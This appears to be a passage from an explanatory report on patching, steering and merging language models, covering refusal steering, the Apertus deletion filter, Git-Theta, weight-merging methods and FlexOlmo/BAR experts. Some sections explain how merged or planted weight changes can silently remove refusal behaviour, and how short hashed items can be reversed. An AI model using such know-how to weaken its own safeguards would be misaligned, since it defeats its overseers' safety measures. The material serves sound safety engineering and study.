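A developer can also patch a model with a steering vector. The simplest version adds the same vector, αr, to a layer's activation h on every input, where r is a direction associated with refusing and α sets the strength. One way to find r is to run the model on a harmless prompt followed by a refusal and on the same prompt followed by an agreement to help, then take the difference between the activations. Because the prompt is the same, the difference mostly reflects refusal and not the subject of the request.

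Constant steering pushes towards refusal even when someone asks for a recipe. Conditional steering adds a gate, much like the one in Murty and colleagues' patches but with only two positions. The developer extracts a second direction, c, by contrasting unsafe prompts with safe ones. While the model reads a prompt, the software takes the part of h that lies along c and calculates s, the cosine similarity between h and that part. It then applies the rule

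h → h + αr if s > θ, and otherwise leaves h alone

With c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the part of h along c is (3, 0) and s is 3/5 = 0.6. This is above a threshold θ of 0.5, so steering would switch on. With h = (1, 4), s is about 0.24, so the model would run without steering.

Two newer methods vary the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation h by a matrix built to return almost zero for harmless prompts and roughly the refusal vector r for harmful ones. It uses the same null-space idea as AlphaEdit, but applies it to activations. AdaSteer adds two vectors, one that steers towards refusal and one that counteracts it, and calculates their strengths for each prompt.

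### How far does the damage spread?

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how these four methods affect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which the refusal results for learned prefixes do not show. They cut 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections to 15,314, ran these on eight open-weight models, and used a classifier to find unsafe replies that actually answered the request. They then ranked the candidates, read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 per model, 400 in all. Each is a failure that the model actually produced, because a patch has nothing to fix if the model already refuses the prompt.

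For every failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful aim but change the wording, language, punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five are harmless requests with the same structure, and five use the same key words in a harmless way. The patched model should refuse the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

The table gives results for two of the four models in the main experiment.

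| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU | Mistral 7B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.28% | 32.2% | 99.2% | 62.00% |
| Constant | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.09% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 40.38% |
| Conditional | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.21% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 60.84% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.78% | 73.2% | 95.8% | 51.71% |
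| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.47% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 50.15% |

With conditional steering, Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. The repair would have looked nearly perfect to a developer who checked only the harmful prompts and MMLU. Exam questions about history or chemistry probably seldom activate the gate, so MMLU largely misses the prompts that the patch affects.

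The reverse happened on Mistral, where AlphaSteer and AdaSteer preserved about 96% of the harmless neighbours but lowered the MMLU score by more than ten points. A developer therefore needs both tests. Constant steering was the least selective method on these small models. On Gemma 3 4B, it cut the share of harmless neighbours answered from 98.8% to 28.4%.

The neighbours also help show what a patch reacts to. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as a harmful one but a different subject. On Gemma, conditional steering reacted more to shared words. If the clinics steered their model to refer dose questions to the formulary, they could test it with a question about the maximum number of visitors, which has the same structure as a dose question, and one about the drug's side effects, which shares its words.

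The methods ranked differently on a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights. Constant steering preserved 94.5% of the harmless neighbours, but the model refused only 62.5% of the harmful prompts. With AlphaSteer, those figures were 74.8% and 79.7%.

There are reasons to treat the exact figures with care. When a different language model, GPT-4o, wrote the neighbours, conditional steering's loss on Llama 3.1 8B was 37.6 points instead of 26.3. The classifier that recognised refusals agreed with the majority of human judges on 92.6% of 202 replies, but the test counts any reply to a harmless prompt as preserved unless it is a refusal, so a wrong or garbled answer passes. Canesse and colleagues also built one broad patch for each method and model, then examined it around 50 failures. A patch aimed at a single failure might do less damage nearby, or miss more variants.

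### The Apertus output filter

Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, run the Swiss AI Initiative together with the country's supercomputing centre. The initiative released the open-weight model Apertus in September 2025. People can ask the developers to delete their personal data, but the developers cannot change copies that others have downloaded. The model was supposed to be patched with an output filter.

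Under the original use policy, quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum, the developers would regularly publish a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests they had received. Users could apply the file to remove personal data from the model's output, and were strongly advised to download and apply it every six months. The policy also made each user independently responsible under data-protection law for the personal data they process.

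No such file appears to have been issued. The model card (the page that documents a model) for the first release, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, states that no output filter is currently provided, directly above the advice to apply one every six months. The developers released version 1.5 on July 24, 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Its card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, has no filter either. Neither card gives a reason, though there may not yet have been a deletion request that called for a filter.

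The newer card also replaces the plan for handling deletion requests. The developers now intend to filter their training data and release new weights at least twice a year, and they advise users to download the new weights every six months. Users would then get a whole new model instead of a small patch, and a company that has fine-tuned Apertus would have to repeat the fine-tuning each time.

A new release is not in itself evidence of unlearning in the strict sense. Version 1.5 continued training from version 1.0 instead of starting again, so filtering the added text cannot remove what the model had already learned from the first 15 trillion tokens.

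A hash filter would have had its own gaps. A hash function turns text into a short code of fixed length, and the same text always produces the same code. The filter would cut the model's reply into pieces, hash each piece and look for the resulting codes in the file. This takes little computing, because a 300-word reply contains only 897 sequences of one, two or three words. But changing one letter produces an unrelated code, so the filter would miss a listed phrase that was spelled differently.

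Such a filter catches exact copies. If the file holds the code for "Anna Müller", the filter finds that name but misses "A. Müller" or a misspelling. Converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation before hashing would catch a few more variants, such as "ANNA MÜLLER". The filter would also block the name when it refers to a different Anna Müller, including one the user has good reason to write about. Longer items, such as a full address, cause fewer false alarms but are easier for the model to phrase differently. The policy's clause on the filter does not specify which pieces of text the developers would hash.

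Hashing is meant to let the developers publish the list without printing the personal data in it, but it hides very little when the items are short. There are only a billion possible nine-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and compare the results with the file. Adding a secret key to each item before hashing would prevent this, but everyone who runs the filter would need the key.

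### Size, stacking and removal

| Patch | Size | How to undo it | Several at once | How a user can leave it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written condition and correction | A sentence, for a model with a trained gate | Delete the sentence | Many in the library, but only one acts on each input | Leave it out of the library |
| Learned prefix | 204,800 numbers for Llama-2-7B | Stop adding it to the input | Earlier repairs largely lost in tests | Load the model without it |
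| Constant or conditional steering | About 70,000 numbers or fewer for Llama 3.1 8B | Remove the hook | Vectors can be added together, but may conflict | Run the model without the hook |
| Hash filter | One short code for each item | Switch it off | Lists combine without interfering | Never download the file |

The steering figure assumes one vector of 4,096 numbers at each of the model's 16 middle layers, plus one more vector for the condition. AlphaSteer's matrix for just one of these layers has about 16.8 million numbers, so a patch for all 16 would be more than a thousand times the size of the learned prefix if stored in full.

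Hash lists combine well because each code works independently. Prefixes and steering vectors can interfere with each other because they all feed into the same calculation, where one patch changes the input to the next. Canesse and colleagues leave the interference between many simultaneous repairs to future work. Until someone measures it, a vendor with several faults to fix would do better to train one prefix on all of them together, or to retest every earlier repair whenever it adds a new one.

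Users can leave off any of these patches without special skill, often by accident. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. A filter would have protected people only where someone had downloaded and attached it. The clinics could lower that risk by packaging the model and its patch with a script that won't start if the patch is missing.

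Constant steering could be built into the model file. Adding αr to a layer's activation has the same effect as adding it to that layer's bias, a fixed list of numbers that some models store beside their weights. An engineer could therefore write the vector into the file, and every copy would include the repair. Conditional steering can't be stored this way because what it adds depends on the input. It does less damage to harmless requests on small models, but it is easier to lose when the model is copied.

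## How can changes from many contributors be combined?

Suppose the clinics have corrected the dose in their model, a hospital abroad has improved the same model's Portuguese, and a university has trained it to refuse a class of harmful requests. Each group has its own altered copy, but they all want one model with every change. Programmers combine their changes this way when they build open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and alter. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel proposed that large communities develop models the same way.

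Raffel complained that developers never updated pretrained models, and that people used each one until a better one came along. If the programming language Python had never been updated after its first release, it would lack true-or-false variables and thousands of bug fixes contributed by volunteers.

### Raffel's proposal

Programmers send each other patches that list only the lines they have changed. Ordinary training changes the whole file of model weights, so Raffel wanted contributors to use methods that alter few weights or add small new components. Low-rank updates are one such method.

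In software, a merge conflict occurs when two people make incompatible changes, and someone has to resolve it. For models, Raffel's starting point was to average the contributors' updates, but this can work badly when the contributors have trained on different kinds of data.

Software maintainers also run automatic tests before they accept a change. In 2023, the usual way to judge a pretrained model was to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks and measure the results, which would cost too much to repeat for every proposed change. Raffel suggested reusing earlier fine-tuning, or building models that can attempt all the tasks without more fine-tuning, as today's chat models can. Deciding which results are acceptable would still be hard.

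Version numbers tell a program's users how much has changed. Raffel sketched an equivalent for models:

| Release | What changes in the model | What users could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small subset of the weights | No significant loss on the supported tasks |
| Minor | Possibly the architecture, but most weights stay | The same inputs and outputs, and the intended performance |
| Major | Possibly everything | A model for the same uses |

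The clinics' dose correction would be a patch release. A company with a product built on the model could install the patch with little retesting, if the maintainers kept their promise about supported tasks.

The last part of the proposal is reusable modules. A community could extend a shared core model with a module for a new language or for looking things up in Wikipedia. Each module would come with a list of the core versions it works with, as software packages do.

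### Where the comparison with software fails

A reviewer can read a patch to a program and see what it does, but a patch to a model is a list of numbers, and one with a planted fault looks like any other. Maintainers therefore have to judge a contribution by testing the model's answers and by what they know about the contributor.

Two harmless changes can also cause harm together. This happens in software as well, but programmers can read both changes and work out how they interact. Suppose a model multiplies a danger signal by two weights, u and v, both equal to 1, and refuses a request when uv is at least 0.5. One contributor lowers u to 0.7 for an unrelated purpose, and another lowers v to 0.7. Either change alone leaves uv at 0.7, so the model still refuses. With both changes, uv falls to 0.49 and the model complies. The contributors changed different weights, so a search for overlapping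 changes would find no conflict.

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that merging models trained on certain combinations of tasks causes a severe loss of performance with every merging method tested. These failures correlated strongly with incompatibility between the models' internal representations, but hardly at all with measures of conflict between their weights.

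### Tracking changes with Git-Theta

Most programmers track their work with Git, which stores a project's history as a series of snapshots. Contributors work on separate branches and merge them later. Git suits small text files, but a model is usually one very large file of numbers. Git LFS, a common extension for large files, saves a complete new copy whenever any part of the file changes.

*Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) presents a Git extension that divides a model file into parameter groups, such as individual weight matrices. When a contributor records a new version, the extension stores only the groups that have changed. For a low-rank update, it can store just the two thin matrices and rebuild the full weights when someone requests that version.

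Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so an exact comparison could report changes that nobody made. Git-Theta instead gives each group of numbers a fingerprint that is very likely to stay the same when the numbers are almost identical. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that a difference it ignores could still affect the model's predictions.

If two branches have changed the same group, Git-Theta lets the user keep either version, average the two, or go back to the version before both changes. In the example above, it would report no conflict if u and v belonged to different matrices.

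The researchers tested the system on T0 3B, a language model with three billion weights. They trained it on one task with low-rank updates, fully fine-tuned it for two other tasks on separate branches, averaged the branches, and removed some unused entries from its vocabulary. The table shows how much storage each step used and how long it took to record.

| Step | Storage, Git LFS | Storage, Git-Theta | Time, Git LFS | Time, Git-Theta |
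|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB | 2 min 25 s | 14 min 24 s |
| Low-rank training | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB | 2 min 22 s | 7 min 47 s |
| Full fine-tuning, first branch | 11.4 GB | 10.62 GB | 2 min 24 s | 13 min 21 s |
| Full fine-tuning, second branch | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB | 2 min 23 s | 10 min 35 s |
| Averaging the branches | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB | 2 min 23 s | 15 min 51 s |
| Removing vocabulary entries | 11.4 GB | Almost nothing | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 41 s |

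Kandpal and colleagues give totals of 57.0 GB for Git LFS and 41.5 GB for Git-Theta, a saving of 27%. But six copies of 11.4 GB add up to 68.4 GB, which would make the saving 39%. Either way, the large savings came from the two small changes. Full fine-tuning still took more than 10 GB each time. Averaging did too, because it produces a new value for every weight that differs.

Git-Theta now seems to be dormant, although its project page describes it as under active development. Ecosyste.ms' *git-theta*, an automatic listing, showed in May 2024 that the latest release was a year old. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / r-three / git-theta issue stats* counted one proposed code change and no new reports of problems in the year to July 2025. According to the project page, Git-Theta's merging tools have been tested only on two branches at a time.

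Many developers share models through the Hub, a website run by Hugging Face, which has replaced Git LFS with its own storage system, Xet. By July 2025, 500,000 repositories had moved to Xet and more than a million people were using it, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025). The system splits files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores only those that have changed, as described in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. This works for any kind of file, but the chunks don't correspond to meaningful parts of a model. Full fine-tuning would probably change nearly every chunk, and merging weights requires other tools.

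### Four ways to merge weights

Common merging methods require every contributor to start from the same original weights, W₀. The order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, so models trained separately from scratch may represent the same feature with different neurons. Averaging them without first matching their neurons would mix unrelated weights.

If contributor i ends up with the weights Wᵢ, the difference from the original is called a task vector:

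τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

**Averaging** the models of n contributors is the same as adding the average task vector to the original:

W = W₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

**Task arithmetic** lets the person merging the models choose how much of each change to include. In the notation of Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, it gives

W = W₀ + λ(α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ)

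Here αᵢ is the weight on contributor i's change, and λ scales the combined change. When every αᵢ is 1, setting λ = 1 adds the changes in full, and setting λ = 1/n averages the n changes. A negative αᵢ subtracts that contributor's change, which can serve as a crude form of unlearning.

**Fisher weighting**, which Michael Matena and Raffel proposed in 2021, gives more say to the model that is more sensitive to a particular weight. For each weight w,

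w = (F₁w₁ + F₂w₂ + … + Fₙwₙ) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

Fᵢ measures how sensitive model i is to that weight. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to the weight, similar to the measure Ataee and Triantafillou used for unlearning. Each contributor has to calculate Fᵢ on suitable examples and send one extra number for every weight.

**TIES** tries to stop changes from cancelling each other out. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes in each layer. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes to decide whether the merged change should be positive or negative. It discards changes with the opposite sign and averages the remaining nonzero ones.

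Suppose that two contributors send patches for the same three weights:

A = (0.4, 0, −0.2) and B = (−0.1, 0.3, 0)

The Fisher row in the table uses assumed sensitivities to these weights of 1, 1 and 4 for contributor A's model, and 9, 4 and 1 for B's.

| Method | Merged patch | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (0.15, 0.15, −0.1) | Half of each change that only one patch makes, and more than half of A's change to the first weight |
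| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (0.3, 0.3, −0.2) | A quarter of A's change to the first weight, and the direction of B's |
| Fisher weighting | (−0.05, 0.24, −0.16) | All of A's change to the first weight, and a fifth of each of the other changes |
| TIES without trimming | (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) | All of B's change to the first weight |

Averaging includes A's zero for the second weight, which pulls the merged change toward zero, while TIES leaves it out of the average. A contributor who left a weight unchanged may have had no interest in it, or may have relied on its old value. The patch doesn't show which, but the Fisher sensitivities give some indication.

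Where the changes to the first weight conflict, TIES keeps the larger one, 0.4, while Fisher weighting favors B's smaller one because B's model is nine times as sensitive to that weight. If B were the university's safety patch, the small change that TIES discards might be what made the model refuse.

Low-rank updates need extra care. Let P₁Q₁ and P₂Q₂ be two such updates. It is tempting to average their thin matrices separately, but the product is then

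¼(P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂ + P₁Q₂ + P₂Q₁)

The last two terms mix one contributor's matrix with the other's and correspond to nothing either of them trained. Multiplying out each update before merging avoids this, but the result can have twice the rank. A community that keeps adding low-rank updates will therefore slowly lose the advantage of small files.

### How many contributions can one model take?

In the largest experiment on this question, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, evaluated 10,866 merged models built on bases with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. For each base, they trained nine specialists: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. They merged these in many combinations and measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on text that they had kept out of training. The average loss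 for k merged specialists closely followed

L(k) = L∞ + A / (k + b)

L∞ is a lower limit on the loss that depends on the size of the base model, A determines how much merging can still reduce the loss, and b is a small correction. Merging five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement seen with nine, and merging six gave 90%. With eight specialists, the choice among four merging methods changed the loss by at most about 2%.

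A model with one weight shows where this shape comes from. Let the loss be ½h(x − x∗)², where x is the change to the weight, x∗ is the best possible change and h sets how steeply the loss rises. If the contributors' changes have mean μ and variance s², the average of k independent changes has mean μ and variance s²/k. The expected loss is then

½h(μ − x∗)² + hs² / (2k)

Adding contributors reduces only the second term, the noise in their individual changes. It doesn't change the first term, which reflects how wrong their changes are on average. Going from one contributor to five removes 80% of the noise term, so adding more can remove at most the remaining 20%.

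The law predicts average performance, so it is weak evidence that any single patch will survive merging. Averaging nine models shrinks a change that only one contributor made to a ninth of its original size. The merged model may predict text better across all nine subjects and still give the old dose. Wang and colleagues also note that scores on practical tasks can level off sooner than the loss. Merging about three specialists gave their Llama models most of the gain on such tasks.

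Their main specialist models were trained with the same recipe, which contributors in a real community would seldom share. Hitit and colleagues took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged up to 12 versions at a time and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only merging method that reliably beat both the base model and the best individual version, and the average gain was generally below 1%.

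TIES stayed close to the base model's performance, which its settings may partly explain. The version in that study divides the surviving changes by the total number of models, including those whose changes it discarded, and then multiplies the result by λ = 0.1. Patches A and B would merge to (0.02, 0.015, −0.01), a twentieth of the TIES patch in the table. Such a small change could hardly help or harm the model much. The researchers had selected these settings in a separate step, so settings that allowed larger changes may have done worse.

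*Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) proves an upper bound on merging and argues that the useful space for changes fills up quickly, so adding models beyond some threshold brings no significant improvement. These findings don't establish a safe number of contributions. Five or six similar specialists can be worth merging, a dozen assorted models may yield almost nothing, and an incompatible combination can fail regardless of the method.

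### Does merging preserve safety behaviour?

Merging models that are each safe can produce an unsafe one. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that popular merging methods, including plain interpolation and Fisher weighting, can make the merged model highly misaligned. Refusal, like other behaviours, depends on the weights, and merging may not preserve it unless the formula is designed to do so.

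Averaging models can dilute a safety contribution. In an experiment at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026, *Train Separately, Merge Together*) trained specialist models for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety from the same model with seven billion weights. On a group of five safety tests, the original model scored 51.3, the safety specialist 94.6, and a simple average of separately trained models 78.5.

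Averaging seems to have kept very little of what the safety specialist added. The other three specialists scored between 72.7 and 79.1 without any dedicated safety data, probably because all of them had also trained on a general set of instructions. The comparison isn't exact, since the specialists had a different architecture from the averaged models.

Merging can also weaken safety when only one contributor is involved. Developers sometimes average a tuned model with its own base to recover abilities that tuning has damaged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. As the share of the base model increased, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions used in unlearning research stayed almost flat, but these questions test knowledge, so a flat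 score doesn't show that the merged model still refuses to help.

The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The measurements fit this argument, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it, because a network's behaviour may not change steadily between two sets of weights. Even if the argument holds, the merge could be less safe than the tuned model, which matters to a clinic that adopted the tuned model because it was safer than the base.

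Some methods try to preserve safety during the merge. *AlignMerge* describes SafeMerge, which compares each layer's update with that of a safety-trained reference model and reverts the layers whose updates point in too different a direction. SafeMerge reduced harmful outputs in Llama 2 and Qwen models with negligible loss of usefulness. Another method adds artificial safety examples to the data that guides the merge. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model's safety may vary with the ability in use, so a good average score could hide a weakness in one subject. The university's refusal patch would need testing on medical questions and in Portuguese once the other changes were in place.

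### Experts that contributors can add and withdraw

Contributors interfere less if each one trains a separate part of the model. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a transformer layer with several, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. Developers usually train the experts and the router together on all the data.

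FlexOlmo, a model from Ai2 and several universities, lets contributors train their experts separately. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organisations such as hospitals, which may have useful data that they are not allowed to share. A contributor goes through these steps:

1. Download a public model and make a second copy of its feed-forward blocks.
2. Freeze the original blocks and all the shared parts, including attention.
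3. Train the copy on private data, with the frozen original running beside it as another expert.
4. Send the trained copy to the maintainers, along with a short list of numbers for the router. The data stays at home.

Because every expert learns to work beside the same frozen blocks, the experts also work fairly well beside each other. The maintainers put them all into one model. For a token with hidden state x, expert i receives the score

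sᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The vector rᵢ is the contributor's list of numbers, which starts as an average description of the contributor's documents and is then adjusted in training. The negative number bᵢ makes the router less likely to choose an expert, because during training each one was weighed only against the public expert. The model converts the chosen experts' scores into shares that add up to 1 and mixes their outputs in those proportions. If it chose only the public expert, with a score of 2, and a medical expert, with a score of 1, they would contribute about 73% and 27% of the mix.

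The table compares this design with other ways of combining a public model and specialists in mathematics, programming and educational text. The average covers 24 tasks.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Average of all the models' weights | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Weighted mix of the models' predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
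| FlexOlmo, experts not trained beside the public one | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training on public data | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, same computing | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the computing | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Averaging lost most of the specialist's mathematical ability, while FlexOlmo kept all of it. FlexOlmo's average score was 7.9 points lower without training alongside the public expert. Joint training outperformed FlexOlmo only when it used twice as much compute, and it would have required all contributors to share their data.

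Shi and colleagues then built a larger version with the public expert and seven others, trained on data such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers. They report an average improvement of 41% over the public model in their summary, but the averages in their results rise from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24%. The best competing method reached 47.6. The "private" collections were mostly stand-ins made from data the researchers could obtain, so the experiment didn't test the problems of real institutions, such as inconsistent records.

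### Withdrawing data, and what can leak

A contributor who changes their mind can ask the maintainers to delete the expert trained on their data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. In the basic design, this removal meets the strict definition of unlearning because it leaves no trace of the news data. The other experts never trained on that data, and the shared parts stayed frozen.

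The optional router training weakens the guarantee slightly. It uses public documents chosen because they resemble each contributor's private data, and it adjusts all the router vectors together. After a contributor withdraws, the maintainers would have to repeat this step without that contributor to be sure that none of their influence remained.

Withdrawal also works only for whole experts. If one patient asked the clinics to remove a set of letters, the clinics would have to retrain their expert without those letters or withdraw it. Retraining would take a lot of computing at the scale of this experiment. Each contributor trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the public model. Training the public model took 512 graphics processors three days, so at the same pace, training an expert on one processor would take at least 77 days. A national health service might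 manage that more easily than a small network of clinics.

An expert can memorise text, so sharing it can reveal some of the training data even if the contributor never shares the data itself. Shi and colleagues took the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and had each model continue every opening ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public model, which had never seen them, 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on them, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. Even 0.7% would be far too high for discharge letters. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a training method that sets a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the weights.

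The combined model also grows with each contributor. With eight experts, FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights, compared with seven billion for the public model, so each new expert adds about 4.3 billion. Danish Foundation Models, a Danish-language model project, found the combined model too large for its partners' machines. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), researchers in the project built a version called FlexMoRE, which replaces most of the experts with low-rank updates. Its best configuration outperformed a comparable model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the weights. Reasoning tasks needed higher ranks than tasks that relied mainly on knowledge.

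### Separate experts for behaviour

FlexOlmo combines knowledge from different collections of text, but its method failed when researchers used it to teach new behaviour. Morrison and colleagues trained a tool-use expert with the shared parts of the model frozen. It scored 20.3 on a test of calling other programs, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no such training. The expert had to learn new tokens, but the table that represents tokens was frozen. When the researchers unfroze that table and the output layer, the score rose to 46.4. For reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they had to unfreeze everything the experts share, including attention. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* reports that the model otherwise learned nothing from the rewards.

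The BAR method unfreezes more of the shared parts at each stage of training. It then averages the contributors' versions of those parts, keeps the experts separate and trains a new router on 5% of the instruction data. The table compares BAR with other ways to give the original model the same four specialisms. "Mid-training" is an extra stage of training on a large body of specialist text before the model learns to follow instructions.

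| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Programming | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Averaged weights, without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
| Averaged weights, with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Retraining on everything, without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
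| Retraining on everything, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

BAR preserved nearly all of the safety expert's gain, while averaging the models' weights lost most of it. Averaging left the model unusable when the specialists had gone through mid-training, probably because their weights had moved too far apart. Full retraining scored slightly higher overall than BAR, but it requires the original checkpoint and all the data.

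The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 with BAR, although Morrison and colleagues describe BAR as causing no degradation to existing domains. Retraining also lowered the score by about five points, half as much as BAR did, so the new data may account for part of the fall. A hospital that used the original model mainly for conversation might prefer to keep that model.

To replace one BAR expert, contributors need to train only the new expert and the router. When the researchers replaced the programming expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the combined model's programming score rose by 16.5 points. Its other scores changed by −0.5 to +1.9 points.

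Removing a contribution completely is harder than in FlexOlmo, because each contributor's training also affects the shared parts of the model, which are averaged. Deleting a contributor's expert would leave their effect on that average in place. To remove it, the maintainers would have to keep every contributor's version of the shared parts, average them again without the departing contributor's version, and retrain the router.

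Upgrading the public model would currently require all contributors to retrain their experts, because each BAR expert has learned to work with one particular version of that model. Even a modest improvement to the public model could therefore have the consequences of a major release in Raffel's numbering.

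## Do communities maintain models together in practice?

Raffel hoped that communities would maintain models for years, as programmers often do with open-source software, but on Hugging Face most people move on within weeks. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected records of 1,122,334 models that 247,838 authors had posted there by December 10, 2024. Users can comment on a model or send its owner a pull request, which is a proposed change to the model's files. Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5%, had received either.

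On those models, activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. The 43-day figure is rough because a bot or a single late question can raise it, while models released shortly before the study ended lower it. A model that received its first comment in November 2024 could have at most about 40 days of recorded activity.

Fewer than 1% of the models on the site receive most of the downloads, so these averages could hide healthy communities around the few that people depend on. Choksi and colleagues also measured the trend for models with at least ten contributors, using Kendall's τ, which compares activity at every pair of points in time:

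τ = (pairs in which activity rose − pairs in which it fell) / all pairs

Models with more than 100 contributors consistently had a τ below −0.3, which means that activity fell in more than 65% of the pairs if no two values are equal. The decline was stronger in larger communities. In open-source software, by contrast, popular projects usually last longer.

The people who leave a model mostly stay on Hugging Face. Choksi and colleagues followed models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for machine learning on its own chips. Comments surged when a model came out, fell to almost nothing, then surged again around the next release. Many of the comments came from people who couldn't get the model to run. The same pattern appeared among models for finance, role-playing and image generation. Software communities occasionally leave en masse too, as when the community around the office program OpenOffice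 left for a rival version, LibreOffice. Choksi and colleagues compare the pattern on Hugging Face to a departure like that every 50 days.

### What do people change?

When outsiders contribute to a model, they often improve its documentation rather than the model itself, according to Choksi and colleagues. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed count of changes. It covers a sample of 50,000 of the about 380,000 models on the site in November 2023. A language model sorted 235,128 commits (recorded sets of changes) into one or more types each, after its labels had closely matched the researchers' own on small samples.

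| Type of change | Commits | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | 73,438 | 31% | A new setting that makes an image model compatible with another way of generating images |
| Output data | 72,393 | 31% | A copy of the weights in a safer file format |
| Project metadata | 64,377 | 27% | The file that tells Git how to handle large files |
| Pipeline performance | 425 | 0.2% | An updated routine for running a compressed model |

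Much of this activity is setting up a project rather than maintaining it. Across all 380,000 models, the file with Git's settings changed 381,570 times, or about once per model, which is what uploading alone would produce. Castaño and colleagues interpret the many training commits as a growing effort to improve training. But those commits also tend to come in quick succession, which would fit software that saves progress automatically during a single training run.

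Version numbers of the kind Raffel proposed were rare. Only about 550 models, or one in 700, had tagged releases. Castaño and colleagues examined 127 models with at least five releases each, and 1,044 of the roughly 1,200 releases involved documentation. In 27 models examined more closely, the weights changed between releases while the architecture mostly stayed the same, but comparing files can't show whether a change was a repair or more training. Developers' habits may have changed since 2023, because the site has grown several times larger.

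### Geneformer

Geneformer, a model that predicts patterns of gene activity in single cells, is an exception. One researcher maintains it on behalf of a consortium. Choksi and colleagues ranked models by adding up the number of different contributors each week, which rewards steady participation, and examined those at the top. Of these, only Geneformer had both an open training process and no restrictions on use. Its pull requests included substantial technical work. The maintainer replied when users asked for the code behind the published analyses or for the training data in its original form.

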